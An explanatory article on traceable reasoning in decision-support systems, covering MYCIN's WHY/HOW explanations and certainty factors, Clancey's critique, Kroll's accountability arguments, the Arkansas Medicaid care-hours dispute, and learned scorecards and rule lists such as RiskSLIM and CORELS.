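# Traceable reasoning in rule-based decision support and in modern AI models

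## What a traceable decision is and who needs the trace

A decision support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score or classification to help them make a decision. A bank may use one to assess loan applications, and a hospital may use one to help with diagnosis. The decision is traceable if the people who act on it, are subject to it or must answer for it can follow how the system got from its inputs to its output, and can check that account themselves. How hard this is depends largely on the kind of system.

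The older kind of decision-support system is the rule-based system, or expert system, which applies if-then rules written by people to reach its conclusions. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts: a knowledge base that holds the rules, an interpreter that applies them to a case, and an interface for the user's questions. The most famous example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections in the 1970s.

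A neural network contains no such rules. It computes an output from its inputs by arithmetic on a large set of numerical weights learned from data. What it has learned is spread across many weights, so a reason is usually not written down in any single place. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text. It can also write out its working, but that working is more output from the same weights, not a record of the arithmetic.

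### A loan refused in two steps

An invented loan application shows what a trace looks like. The applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 15, both in thousands, and has missed 2 payments. The lender's system has two rules:

1. If missed payments are at least 2 and debt is over 10, risk is high.
2. If risk is high and income is under 35, refuse.

At the start only rule 1 can apply, because nothing on the application form mentions risk. Its conditions hold (2 is at least 2, and 15 is over 10), so the interpreter adds "risk is high" to the facts of the case. That new fact brings rule 2 into play, and since 30 is under 35, the system recommends refusal. A trace is a record of the steps by which a system got from its inputs to its output, and here it has two lines:

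| Step | Facts used | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payments 2, debt 15 | 1 | risk is high |
| 2 | risk is high (from step 1), income 30 | 2 | refuse |

Anyone with the form and the rules can redo this by hand. If a neural network trained on the lender's past decisions refused the same applicant, an engineer could store every multiplication it performed and repeat them exactly, so in a literal sense the network has a trace too. But that record may not contain any step that means "risk is high", or anything else a loan officer would recognise, and a usable trace has to be readable as well as complete. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, observes that an account of an official's decision in terms of neurons would also be too complex to mean anything, and that bureaucracies instead produce selective explanations at a useful level of abstraction.

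### Explanation, justification and transparency

People often run a trace together with three other things.

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, addressed to a particular person. The lender might write to the applicant that it refused the application because of two missed payments and debts of 15,000 on an income of 30,000. The letter draws on the trace but leaves out the rule numbers and the intermediate conclusion, which is roughly what most readers would want. Confalonieri and colleagues summarise Tim Miller's 2019 survey of findings about explanations from philosophy and psychology: people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, pick out one or two causes from many, and expect the explainer to take account of what they already understand.

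This selection leaves room for error. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output, and plausible if the reader finds it convincing. If the lender's letter had blamed a short employment history, the applicant might well have believed it, but the trace would show that neither rule uses employment history. A neural network often has no readable trace to check the letter against, and the explanation is then usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after the decision. One approach is to build a simpler, readable model that imitates the network. Confalonieri and colleagues report that researchers judge such imitations partly on fidelity, which is how accurately they reproduce the network's behaviour. Fidelity is limited evidence that the explanation is faithful, because two models can agree on every applicant in a test while using different information, such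 as debt in one and a postcode where debt is common in the other. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, warns that explanations can turn into "just-so" stories that lend false support to a mistaken idea of what the system is doing.

Even a faithful explanation may describe a bad decision. An explanation describes how the system reached a decision, while a justification gives grounds for thinking that the decision or the rule behind it is right. Kroll's example is a credit model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes, because clothes correlate with income. "Refused because of your coat" would then be a true and complete explanation. Kroll argues that the lender should reject the model anyway, since good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and a borrower can easily change them. The two-rule system has the same weakness in a milder form, because its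 trace gives no reason for setting the income limit at 35. With a limit of 30, the same applicant would not have been refused, and the trace would have looked just as orderly. In the 2020 chapter, Kroll divides the question of whether a system is "correct" into whether it follows the rules its makers laid down, which a trace helps to answer, and whether those are the right rules.

Transparency about how a system was built is another separate concept. It means disclosing that the system exists, what data and methods went into it, and which rules it applies. A lender could publish both of its rules and still refuse someone wrongly, because a clerk typed 2 missed payments where the file has 1, or because the computer was running last year's version. Kroll gives the example of a lottery. Everyone understands how a lottery works, and the program is easy to write, yet an operator can run a software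 draw millions of times in private and announce the run that produced the preferred winner, so knowing the design does not establish what happened in a particular draw. Kroll concludes that transparency is best treated as a means to accountability and is often insufficient on its own.

### What traceability requires beyond a log

A log is a dated record of what a system did, and the two-line table above would make a good entry in one. Traceability, as Kroll and the engineering standards use the word, requires more than a log.

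Kroll's principle in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) is that tracing a system requires establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that accounts for its behaviour. A disaster that Kroll recounts in the 2020 chapter shows why the second and third parts are needed. Thirty-seven seconds after the launch of the first Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, a subroutine tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and crashed. Bad data then reached the guidance software, which swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket veered, began to break apart and destroyed itself. A flawless log of the flight would contain all of these events but not the reason the subroutine was running. The subroutine kept the rocket balanced on the ground and had no use after liftoff, but engineers had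 left it on in case of a brief delay to the launch. The inquiry board found that nobody had analysed or fully understood that choice.

For the refused loan, the principle means that someone should be able to follow the two steps and also find out who set the limit at 35, on what evidence, and what the lender wanted the rule to achieve. Kroll also sets conditions for the records. They must describe what actually happened, nobody may alter them between the event and the review, and both facts must be evident to the reviewer and to anyone who relies on the reviewer's judgement. Even good records do little for accountability if nobody reads them or acts on them.

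Software engineers define traceability more narrowly, as the degree to which someone can show how two or more "logical entities" are related, especially where one precedes the other. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) reports this definition from ISO/IEC/IEEE standard 12207, *Systems and software engineering* (2026), which covers the processes in the life of software from conception to retirement. The standard's examples of logical entities are requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks.

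This definition makes traceability a matter of degree and is about links between things, whereas a log lists events in order of time. The lender would need to connect the refusal to rule 2, rule 2 to the passage of lending policy it implements, and both to the test that someone ran before putting the rule into use. Azarang describes a case in which records existed without such links. A software pipeline approved the release of an AI system based on its evaluation evidence, but the field that should have identified the system was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The one identifier that survived was the same for two different releases, so nobody could tell from the records which system the evidence described.

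Links of this kind can also provide little justification. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the practice under standards such as DO-178C, which governs aircraft software. Engineers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones until a programmer can write code from each without further information, and a trace then ties each piece of code to its requirement. The paper acknowledges that such a trace is not a structured or formal justification, and that a team could build everything first and add all the traces at the end, though it advises against this. A lender could therefore apparently meet the engineering definition with links that staff drew up the week before an audit. Kroll's principle is harder to satisfy that way because it concerns how people actually made the system. Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty for the engineering practice because no programmer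 wrote their weights from low-level requirements, so the final link between requirement and code is missing.

Azarang proposes separating three properties. Provenance is the record of where something came from. Traceability concerns how things relate to one another. Justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step taken, and Azarang stresses that only this check can give a negative answer. Azarang is writing about software releases, but the distinction also applies to decisions about people. Every link from the refusal back to the lending policy could be in place even if nobody had asked whether the evidence supported a limit of 35.

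### Who is asking

At least four parties have an interest in the refused loan, and each has a different question.

An auditor or a court wants to know whether the lender followed its own procedure. The two-step trace is most useful for this question, because the auditor can repeat both steps with the form and the rules and compare results. The auditor still has to confirm that the record is genuine and that these rules were in force on that date.

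The trace is nearly as useful to the developer, who wants to find the fault when something goes wrong. If the system refuses a customer who has paid off every debt, and step 1 of the trace shows a debt of 15, the developer knows to check the data feed rather than the rules. Confalonieri and colleagues note that explanations in this form mainly serve the engineers who maintain a system's knowledge. When the refusals are unwise even though the facts are right and both steps are sound, the trace narrows the search to two rules but doesn't show which one is wrong.

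The applicant wants to know why they were refused and what they can contest. The trace gives them facts to dispute. If one of the two missed payments was the bank's own error, rule 1 no longer applies, so the conclusion "risk is high" and the refusal that depends on it no longer hold. The trace doesn't help an applicant who accepts all the figures but thinks the limit of 35 is unfair. The law determines whether the lender must disclose any of this.

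The loan officer, who has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, gets the least from the trace. The officer needs to know how often applicants whom rule 1 classes as high risk go on to default, and that takes data on many past loans. But the officer can use the trace to see what the system left out. For example, if the applicant missed both payments while in hospital, the officer can see that neither rule took this into account.

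Kroll (2018) argues against putting much weight on single cases. An explanation of one decision cannot show whether a lender's refusals fall unfairly on one group. Kroll would rather have policy reveal the assumptions and choices behind a system, and its makers' reasons for thinking it adequate, than demand an explanation of everything it does. For the auditor and the loan officer, this seems right, or at least half of what they need. It is less convincing for the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment, who gains nothing from a system that performs well on average and needs the trace of their own case.

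Evidence on what such parties prefer in practice is limited. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) worked with a car manufacturer whose staff use a machine-learning model to help decide how much of a customer's labour and parts costs to cover as goodwill. They divided the people concerned into consumers of the model (the assessors), builders (the technical staff) and "breakers" (managers, business specialists and internal reviewers who scrutinise it). The car owner belongs to none of these groups. The researchers expected the breakers to want an overview of how the model behaves, but all three groups generally preferred to look at individual cases.

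They also expected staff to prefer explanations in the form of rules, since the company already had a rule-based system for the same task. Staff instead preferred rankings of which inputs had mattered most. Haas and colleagues suspect this was because the old system had become so complex after a decade of additions that people may no longer have found it interpretable. They concede that many respondents may not have understood the differences between the kinds of explanation on offer, but their guess is still plausible. The loan trace is easy to follow partly because it comes from rules and partly because there are only two of them.

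## How rule-based systems trace their conclusions, and what the trace omits

Anyone can work through a trace of two lending rules by hand. But MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, too many for a doctor to read through while treating a patient. Its builders at Stanford therefore added an explanation program, which used a record of each consultation to answer the doctor's questions. They documented the program in unusual detail, and one of them later published a long analysis of what it could not explain.

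### From a goal to a question

A MYCIN rule has a premise, which lists conditions, and an action, which gives the conclusion to draw if they all hold. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print Rule 009 both in English and in LISP, the programming language that MYCIN used. In LISP the premise is:

`($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))`

SAME tests whether an attribute has a given value. CNTXT is a placeholder for whatever the program is considering, such as the first organism grown from a patient's blood. The premise therefore holds if the organism is Gram-negative (it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain) and is a coccus, or round bacterium. The action, `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`, notes in the patient's record that the organism may be *Neisseria*. The 800 is the rule's weight, 0.8 out of 1, and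 TALLY is the premise's certainty.

In English, Rule 009 concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is *Neisseria*. The rule authors built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, and the program produced this wording by filling in the blanks. A doctor who asked to see a rule therefore read a translation of its code, so the explanation could not become outdated when the code changed, as software manuals often do.

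The lending system worked forward, from the facts on the form to a decision. MYCIN mainly worked backward, from a goal to the facts it needed. If the lending system worked backward, it would start with the goal of deciding whether to refuse. Rule 2 could settle that, but it depends on whether risk is high. Rule 1 could settle whether risk is high, but it depends on the number of missed payments. No rule can infer that number, so the program would ask the clerk.

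Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, that call each other. MONITOR goes through the conditions of a rule in order. When it reaches an attribute whose value is missing, it calls FINDOUT, which looks up every rule that draws conclusions about that attribute and passes each one back to MONITOR. For laboratory results, FINDOUT asks the doctor first and uses the rules only if the doctor does not know.

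Every MYCIN consultation started with the MONITOR procedure trying Rule 092, whose first condition was that some organism required treatment. Rule 090 could establish this if the organism was causing significant disease. Under Rule 038, an organism was probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule inferred where a culture came from, so MYCIN asked the doctor. With a few exceptions, such as basic questions that doctors wanted to see first, MYCIN asked for a fact only when some rule needed it, so it could give a reason for asking.

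As it worked, the program built what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each node is a goal and records the question put to the doctor, the rules tried, and whether each succeeded. For a failed rule, it also records the condition that stopped it. Any new goal a rule sets up goes below that rule. In the fragment that Scott and colleagues print, the top goal is the identity of ORGANISM-1. Rule 009 has failed and Rule 003 has succeeded. The goal of finding the organism's category is below Rule 003, and Rule 037 is below that goal. The lowest goal is to find out whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, which became question 15. The two-line loan table would be one successful branch of such a tree, without the failures.

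### WHY, HOW and the nine questions

The explanation commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the team realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would help doctors. Randall Davis, another team member, then renamed the command WHY, added the history tree so that a doctor could use WHY several times in a row, and created a second command, HOW.

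The WHY command moves up MYCIN's tree of goals. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a doctor types WHY at question 15, and MYCIN shows Rule 037, with the conditions already met listed separately from those still open. MYCIN had established that the organism was a Gram-negative rod and facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up one goal and shows Rule 003, which explains why the category was needed. The culture came from a sterile source, so if the organism matched a member of the category in certain properties, that would be strong evidence (0.9) of its identity.

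HOW lets the doctor go down the tree. The program numbers each condition in its answers, and the doctor can ask how it established any of them. When asked how it had concluded that the organism was facultative, the program cited Rule 027, which had given 0.8 to facultative and 0.2 to anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). For the Gram stain, it replied "You said so" and referred to question 11. Every path down the tree ends either at something the doctor entered or at a goal that no rule or answer could settle.

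WHY and HOW cover only some of the questions a user might ask. Scott and colleagues list nine kinds that an explanation program should handle. The examples here come from their sessions with MYCIN.

| Question | How MYCIN answered it |
|---|---|
| How did the system reach a decision? | For *E. coli*, it listed three rules and the doctor's own tentative answer |
| How did it use a piece of information? | The organism's response to oxygen contributed to three rules and made five others fail |
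| What did it decide about a subproblem? | The category of ORGANISM-1 is Enterobacteriaceae (0.9) |
| Why did it not use a piece of information? | Nine more rules would have used the response to oxygen, but none succeeded |
| Why did it not reach a decision? | Only Rule 033 could have concluded *Streptococcus*, and it requires a coccus; this organism was a rod |
| Why did it need a piece of information? | WHY, as at question 15 |
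| Why did it not need a piece of information? | Only Rule 109 uses the blood count, to judge whether an organism is a contaminant, and that issue never came up |
| How will it find something out? | HOW, for a goal that is still open |
| What is it doing now? | WHY, which displays the current goal and rule |

Three of these questions are about things that did not happen, so a plain log is not enough to answer them. To explain why it had not concluded *Streptococcus*, the program searched its rules for every way of reaching that conclusion, then checked the history tree for what had blocked each one. Rules make contrasting explanations like this easy to produce.

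The program could read its rules, but it could not read the interpreter, the code that decides which rule to try next. Programmers supplied that part of the explanations by hand, building knowledge of the interpreter into a set of routines that each answered one type of question. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating these routines, their answers could have been fluent but wrong.

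The choice of drugs was even harder to trace. The early procedure for picking a first-choice drug, which Shortliffe describes as complex and somewhat arbitrary, was written in ordinary LISP code. Clancey later worked on moving it into rules so that the explanation program could access it.

### Working through the certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's conclusions were uncertain, so the program gave each one a number called a certainty factor. The scale runs from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain), and 0 means no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. A doctor's answer counts as 1 unless the doctor gives a lower figure.

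According to Shortliffe, a premise is as certain as its least certain condition, and the program multiplies that value by the rule's own factor. Suppose the doctor answers question 15 by saying that the infection did not start in hospital. Three of the conditions of Rule 037 are then certain, and the fourth, that the organism is facultative, has a certainty of 0.8. The rule's factor is also 0.8, so the program records the conclusion with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A doctor who saw only the text of the rule, with its "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)", would overestimate the certainty of the conclusion.

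When a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two values *a* and *b* as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). The second rule adds a fraction *b* of the difference between *a* and 1. If the first value is 0.64 and the second is 0.5, the total is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82. The order of the rules does not affect the total.

A real record from Scott and colleagues is harder to read. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that ORGANISM-1 was *E. coli*, it listed the doctor's tentative answer (0.3) and three rules, which raised the running total to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. The answer doesn't show how much each rule contributed, so the reader has to run the formula in reverse. The first rule must have added (0.47 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.24, and the same calculation gives about 0.15 for the second and 0.42 for the third. Rule 003, the last to apply, therefore contributed most.

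So the trace contains enough to check the sum, but it is much harder to say what 0.74 means. It cannot be a probability of 74%, because in the same session MYCIN gave *Bacteroides* 0.7 as the identity of the same organism, and the factors for the eight candidates add up to about 2.5. Shortliffe states that the factors for competing values like these cannot total more than 1. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) gives a general proof that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

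MYCIN's developers discuss other oddities in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Several weak rules soon add up to near-certainty. For example, ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each give 0.97. The result also depends on how an author divides up a rule. A single rule that concludes D with a factor of 0.5 if A, B or C holds gives 0.5 when all three are certain. If it is written as three separate rules, each with a factor of 0.5, the same facts give 0.875.

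Under MYCIN's original formula for conflicting evidence, a single opposing rule could cancel the support of many others. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise a conclusion's certainty factor to 0.999, and one opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unsupported. The team changed the formula in about 1977, and the same case then came out at 0.99.

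The experts also based the factors on more than likelihood. One rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* but leaves out several other organisms that also infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's weight therefore includes a judgement about how harmful it would be to miss *Pseudomonas*. A doctor who reads the trace cannot tell whether MYCIN rated an organism highly because it was likely or because it was dangerous.

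The developers knew about most of these problems but kept the single number, largely because the program's decisions were good and a sounder method would have required experts to estimate two or more quantities for every rule. That was reasonable for a program that had to identify a group of likely organisms. They acknowledge that it would be riskier in a system that has to name a single best diagnosis.

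### What Clancey found missing

William Clancey helped build MYCIN's explanation program, then used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through his tutoring system, GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reports that he was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student. In MYCIN, WHY could only mean "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" A student who asked why the rule was true, or why the question came up at that point, got the same answer.

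His simplest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under 8. The rule goes straight from the age to the prohibition and omits the reason, which is that the drug binds in growing bone and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, a harm people want to avoid. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason. But a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child and discoloured teeth are the lesser harm.

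MYCIN's rule 543 gives *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause if a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available and the patient is taking corticosteroids. The rule omits the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN's knowledge base did not even contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

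The conditions of a rule can also mislead a reader, because they serve different purposes but look alike. A similar rule for alcoholic patients has five conditions. Three describe the situation in which the rule applies, the fourth requires the patient to be over 17, and only the fifth, alcoholism, is evidence about the infection. The author assumed that younger patients would not be alcoholics and added the age condition so the program could skip asking them about it. In the printed rule, being over 17 looks like evidence for a particular bacterium. The rule also never applies to a 16-year-old alcoholic, and nothing in the trace would suggest that this exclusion was an unintended result of skipping the question.

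Clancey found a similar problem in the order of MYCIN's questions. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, hospital infection, a throat condition, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so a student might look for a diagnostic plan in this sequence where there was none. A rule's author, however, chose the order of the conditions inside it according to a plan, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial. The record of a consultation preserves both kinds of order without distinguishing them.

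From these cases Clancey drew a distinction between three kinds of knowledge that a rule leaves out:

- **Strategy** is the plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. With Rule 543, the plan is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes.
- **Structure** is the classification that lets a plan find the relevant rules. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria are among the unusual causes of meningitis.
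- **Support** is the justification for the rule itself, here the effect of steroids on immunity.

Some of MYCIN's rules don't need a causal explanation. They rest on definitions, on the identifying properties of a class of organisms, or on common knowledge, such as the rule that male patients are not pregnant. To justify one of these rules, it is enough to say which kind it is.

The omissions reflect how experienced doctors reason, not carelessness in writing the rules. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been using those reasons. Experienced doctors go directly from the evidence to the conclusion because the steps in between are the same for every patient. Clancey also doubted that adding those steps to the rules would improve diagnosis, since nobody can observe most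 of them. For example, a doctor generally infers the route a bacterium took from the diagnosis, rather than the diagnosis from the route.

The missing knowledge matters in unusual cases. Clancey recalls an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*. Patients would normally have caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can explain these infections, while a program that only associates infection with travel cannot.

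Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new system, NEOMYCIN, with its classifications and strategies written out separately. One of its general rules is to pursue a disease's unusual causes, and it applies to any disease whose causes have been labelled as unusual. The work took many hours with the original authors, who had to help work out what each condition was for. Even then, some of the ordering in NEOMYCIN remained arbitrary because the team had no theory that favoured one order over another.

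A justification has no natural stopping point. Clancey notes that explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, and that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. A false explanation can therefore easily satisfy them. Medical students, for example, learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited that explanation, but the rule it supported was still sound.

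The meaning of terms in the rules could also change. In MYCIN, the "significance" of an organism came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination, so "significant" in a trace could mean either. The same rule number could also refer to different versions of a rule. The Rule 037 that Shortliffe prints requires an aerobic organism and has no condition about hospitals, unlike the version that the doctor saw at question 15.

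### Recording where the rules came from

William Swartout responded to the missing justifications by changing how people build such a program. His system, XPLAIN, gave advice on doses of the heart drug digitalis. According to Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, experts supplied a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles. A second program, the writer, used these to construct the advice program and kept a record of its decisions. The explanations drew on that record.

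Tetracycline illustrates the idea, although it was not one of Swartout's examples. The principle might be to avoid a drug that does lasting harm when a safer one will work, and the fact might be that tetracycline permanently discolours growing teeth. The writer would combine them into a rule against prescribing it to young children. If a user asked about the rule, the system could cite the principle and the fact. This comes close to Kroll's demand that a trace should cover how and why people made a system, though it only goes back as far as the principles, which someone still has to justify. The builders also have to use this method from the start, and it cannot recover the reasons behind 500 rules that experts have already written by hand.

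Wallis and Shortliffe instead put the causal steps into the rules themselves. Their prototype stores chains of cause and effect, such as the one from an overactive parathyroid gland to bone breakdown, then raised calcium in the blood, and then kidney stones. Each concept in a chain has a complexity score and an importance score, and each user has a level of expertise. The program mentions a concept if its complexity is between the user's level and two points above it, or if its importance is at least two points above the user's level.

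A user at level 3 who asks how the gland causes kidney stones gets one intermediate step, high blood calcium. If the user asks for more detail, the limit rises by two points and the answer adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. For a user at level 6, the answer also includes the cells that break down bone. It still mentions blood calcium, which is too simple for that user but scores 8 for importance.

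The prototype could also explain an inference from an effect back to its cause. For example, raised levels of bilirubin, a breakdown product of blood, in the fluid around a fetus suggest that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The prototype described how this breakdown raises bilirubin levels, then listed other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury. This list showed the doctor why the inference was uncertain, whereas MYCIN would express that uncertainty only as a number.

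These explanations have better content than MYCIN's, but they are less closely connected to the computation. When the builders chose not to break a rule into smaller steps, they attached a short written justification to it. The program displays that text but never reasons with it, so a mistake in the text would not affect the advice or show up in tests of the advice. The builders also assigned the scores for complexity and importance by hand. MYCIN's printed rules gave a doctor very little information, but they were the rules the program had used.

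### Care hours in Arkansas

MYCIN's users could question it, but people who are assessed using a rule-based system often cannot. A dispute over home care in Arkansas shows the problems that can result.

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for attendants to help disabled and frail elderly people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began setting the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, according to its *Court Ordered Information*. The answers to an assessment questionnaire placed each person in a tier. Each tier carried a fixed number of hours and left nurses no discretion, according to a summary of the later court case (Midpage, 2017). The method resembles the two lending rules much more than it resembles a neural network.

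The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people received care under the programme. Seven of them sued in January 2017. Before the change, they had received 40 to 56 hours of care a week. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) reported that their hours were cut by an average of 43%, although their conditions had not improved. Legal Aid, which represented them, said they had gone without meals and sat in their own waste. In November 2017, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against cutting their hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

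A nurse who sets the hours can be asked for reasons, but under the new system an explanation had to come from someone who knew the scoring rules and how the vendor had turned them into software. Legal Aid called the system secret. The vendor had also made mistakes, so even an accurate reading of the software would have misled people about what the method was supposed to do. The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered during litigation that the software failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which had reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Without the lawsuit, it adds, the recipients had little opportunity to challenge the decisions.

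Finding out required lawyers and sworn testimony. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that, after a related federal case, a judge ordered the state to reimburse Legal Aid $8,007.30 for depositions. The system was also sensitive to details that a recipient was unlikely to think of checking. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *When a Wildly Irrational Algorithm Makes Crucial Healthcare Decisions*, Legal Aid attorney Kevin De Liban said that a single point in the score, for instance for a fever in the previous three days, could make a huge difference to the result.

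A trace like MYCIN's probably would not have exposed the errors sooner if it only listed the rules that applied, because a missing condition would not appear in the list. But one of the nine questions would have let a recipient ask why the system had not used the diagnosis of cerebral palsy, and the answer might have shown that no rule had taken it into account. Somebody would still have had to compare the software with the method it was meant to implement to recognise this as a mistake. The state had the rules and the means to make that comparison, but the fault came to light only in litigation.

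The courts mostly dealt with a different failure, the state's failure to tell people enough. In the federal case, a recipient named Jacobs won on the claim that the state's notices were inadequate. The state defeated the claim that it had no ascertainable standards, meaning standards that people can find out, according to Justia's record of *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. In the seven recipients' case, a state judge ruled in May 2018 that the public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

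Arkansas could not go back to relying on the nurses either, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. In an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, an agency official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

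## Where readability is lost between scorecards and neural networks

People wrote the rules in MYCIN and in the Arkansas care assessment. In a learned model, a program instead finds the rules or weights that best fit past cases. The result can still be readable, and some learned models are far shorter than MYCIN. Others contain millions of numbers, and models become harder to read in stages between these extremes.

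### Scorecards

A scorecard gives points for each fact about a case, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe an imaginary clinic that uses one to decide whether to fast-track a patient with chest pain to a heart specialist:

`score = 1.0 × (ECG abnormal) + 1.0 × (troponin elevated) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)`

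An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if not, and the clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more. A nurse, Priya, enters an abnormal ECG for a patient over 65 whose troponin result is still pending. The score is 1.5, so the patient waits. When the result comes back elevated, Priya changes that field to 1 and the score rises to 2.5. The physician asks why, and Priya answers that the ECG was abnormal and the troponin elevated. Her answer is complete because those two facts are enough to reach the threshold.

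The clinic then tries a chatbot, which recommends fast-tracking the patient and gives sensible-sounding reasons. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, from elevated to normal. With the scorecard, the score would drop to 1.5 and the patient would wait. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. The staff have no way to check this answer, though a colleague might give the same one. Pafla and colleagues consider the scorecard explainable because changing one field has a fixed effect that everyone can work out in advance. They made up the exchange, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how often real chatbots behave this way.

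The scorecard is also short enough to check completely. Four yes-or-no facts allow 16 combinations, and age never changes the decision in any of them. Without a non-cardiac cause, the score reaches 2 if and only if the ECG and the troponin are both abnormal, whatever the patient's age. With a non-cardiac cause, it can't exceed 1.5. Someone who only looked at the weights would probably assume that being over 65 affected the decision. Another easily spotted weakness is that a pending troponin test scores the same as a normal one.

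Programs can learn scorecards from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes RiskSLIM, which allows only whole-number points between −10 and 10 and adds a penalty for each item a scorecard uses. One of its scorecards uses five items to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The whole-number limit makes it much harder for a program to find a good scorecard, but people find the task hard too, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand.

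### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which only the first rule that fits a case applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that learns such lists. From data on arrests in Broward County, Florida, it produced this one, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

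1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The trace of a prediction is a single line, though the reader has to remember that every earlier rule failed. Any reader can see that the list oddly predicts arrest for a man of 20 with a clean record, but not for the same man at 21 or for a woman of 20 with the same record. A court that objects to using sex as a factor can see without an expert that the list uses it.

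CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

`share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules`

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting errors by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds them one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best value that any completion could reach. If that is worse than the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and everything that could grow from it. When nothing remains to try, the surviving list is provably the best. The proof covers only the training data and the candidate rules that CORELS had to choose from, so another kind of model could still do better on new cases.

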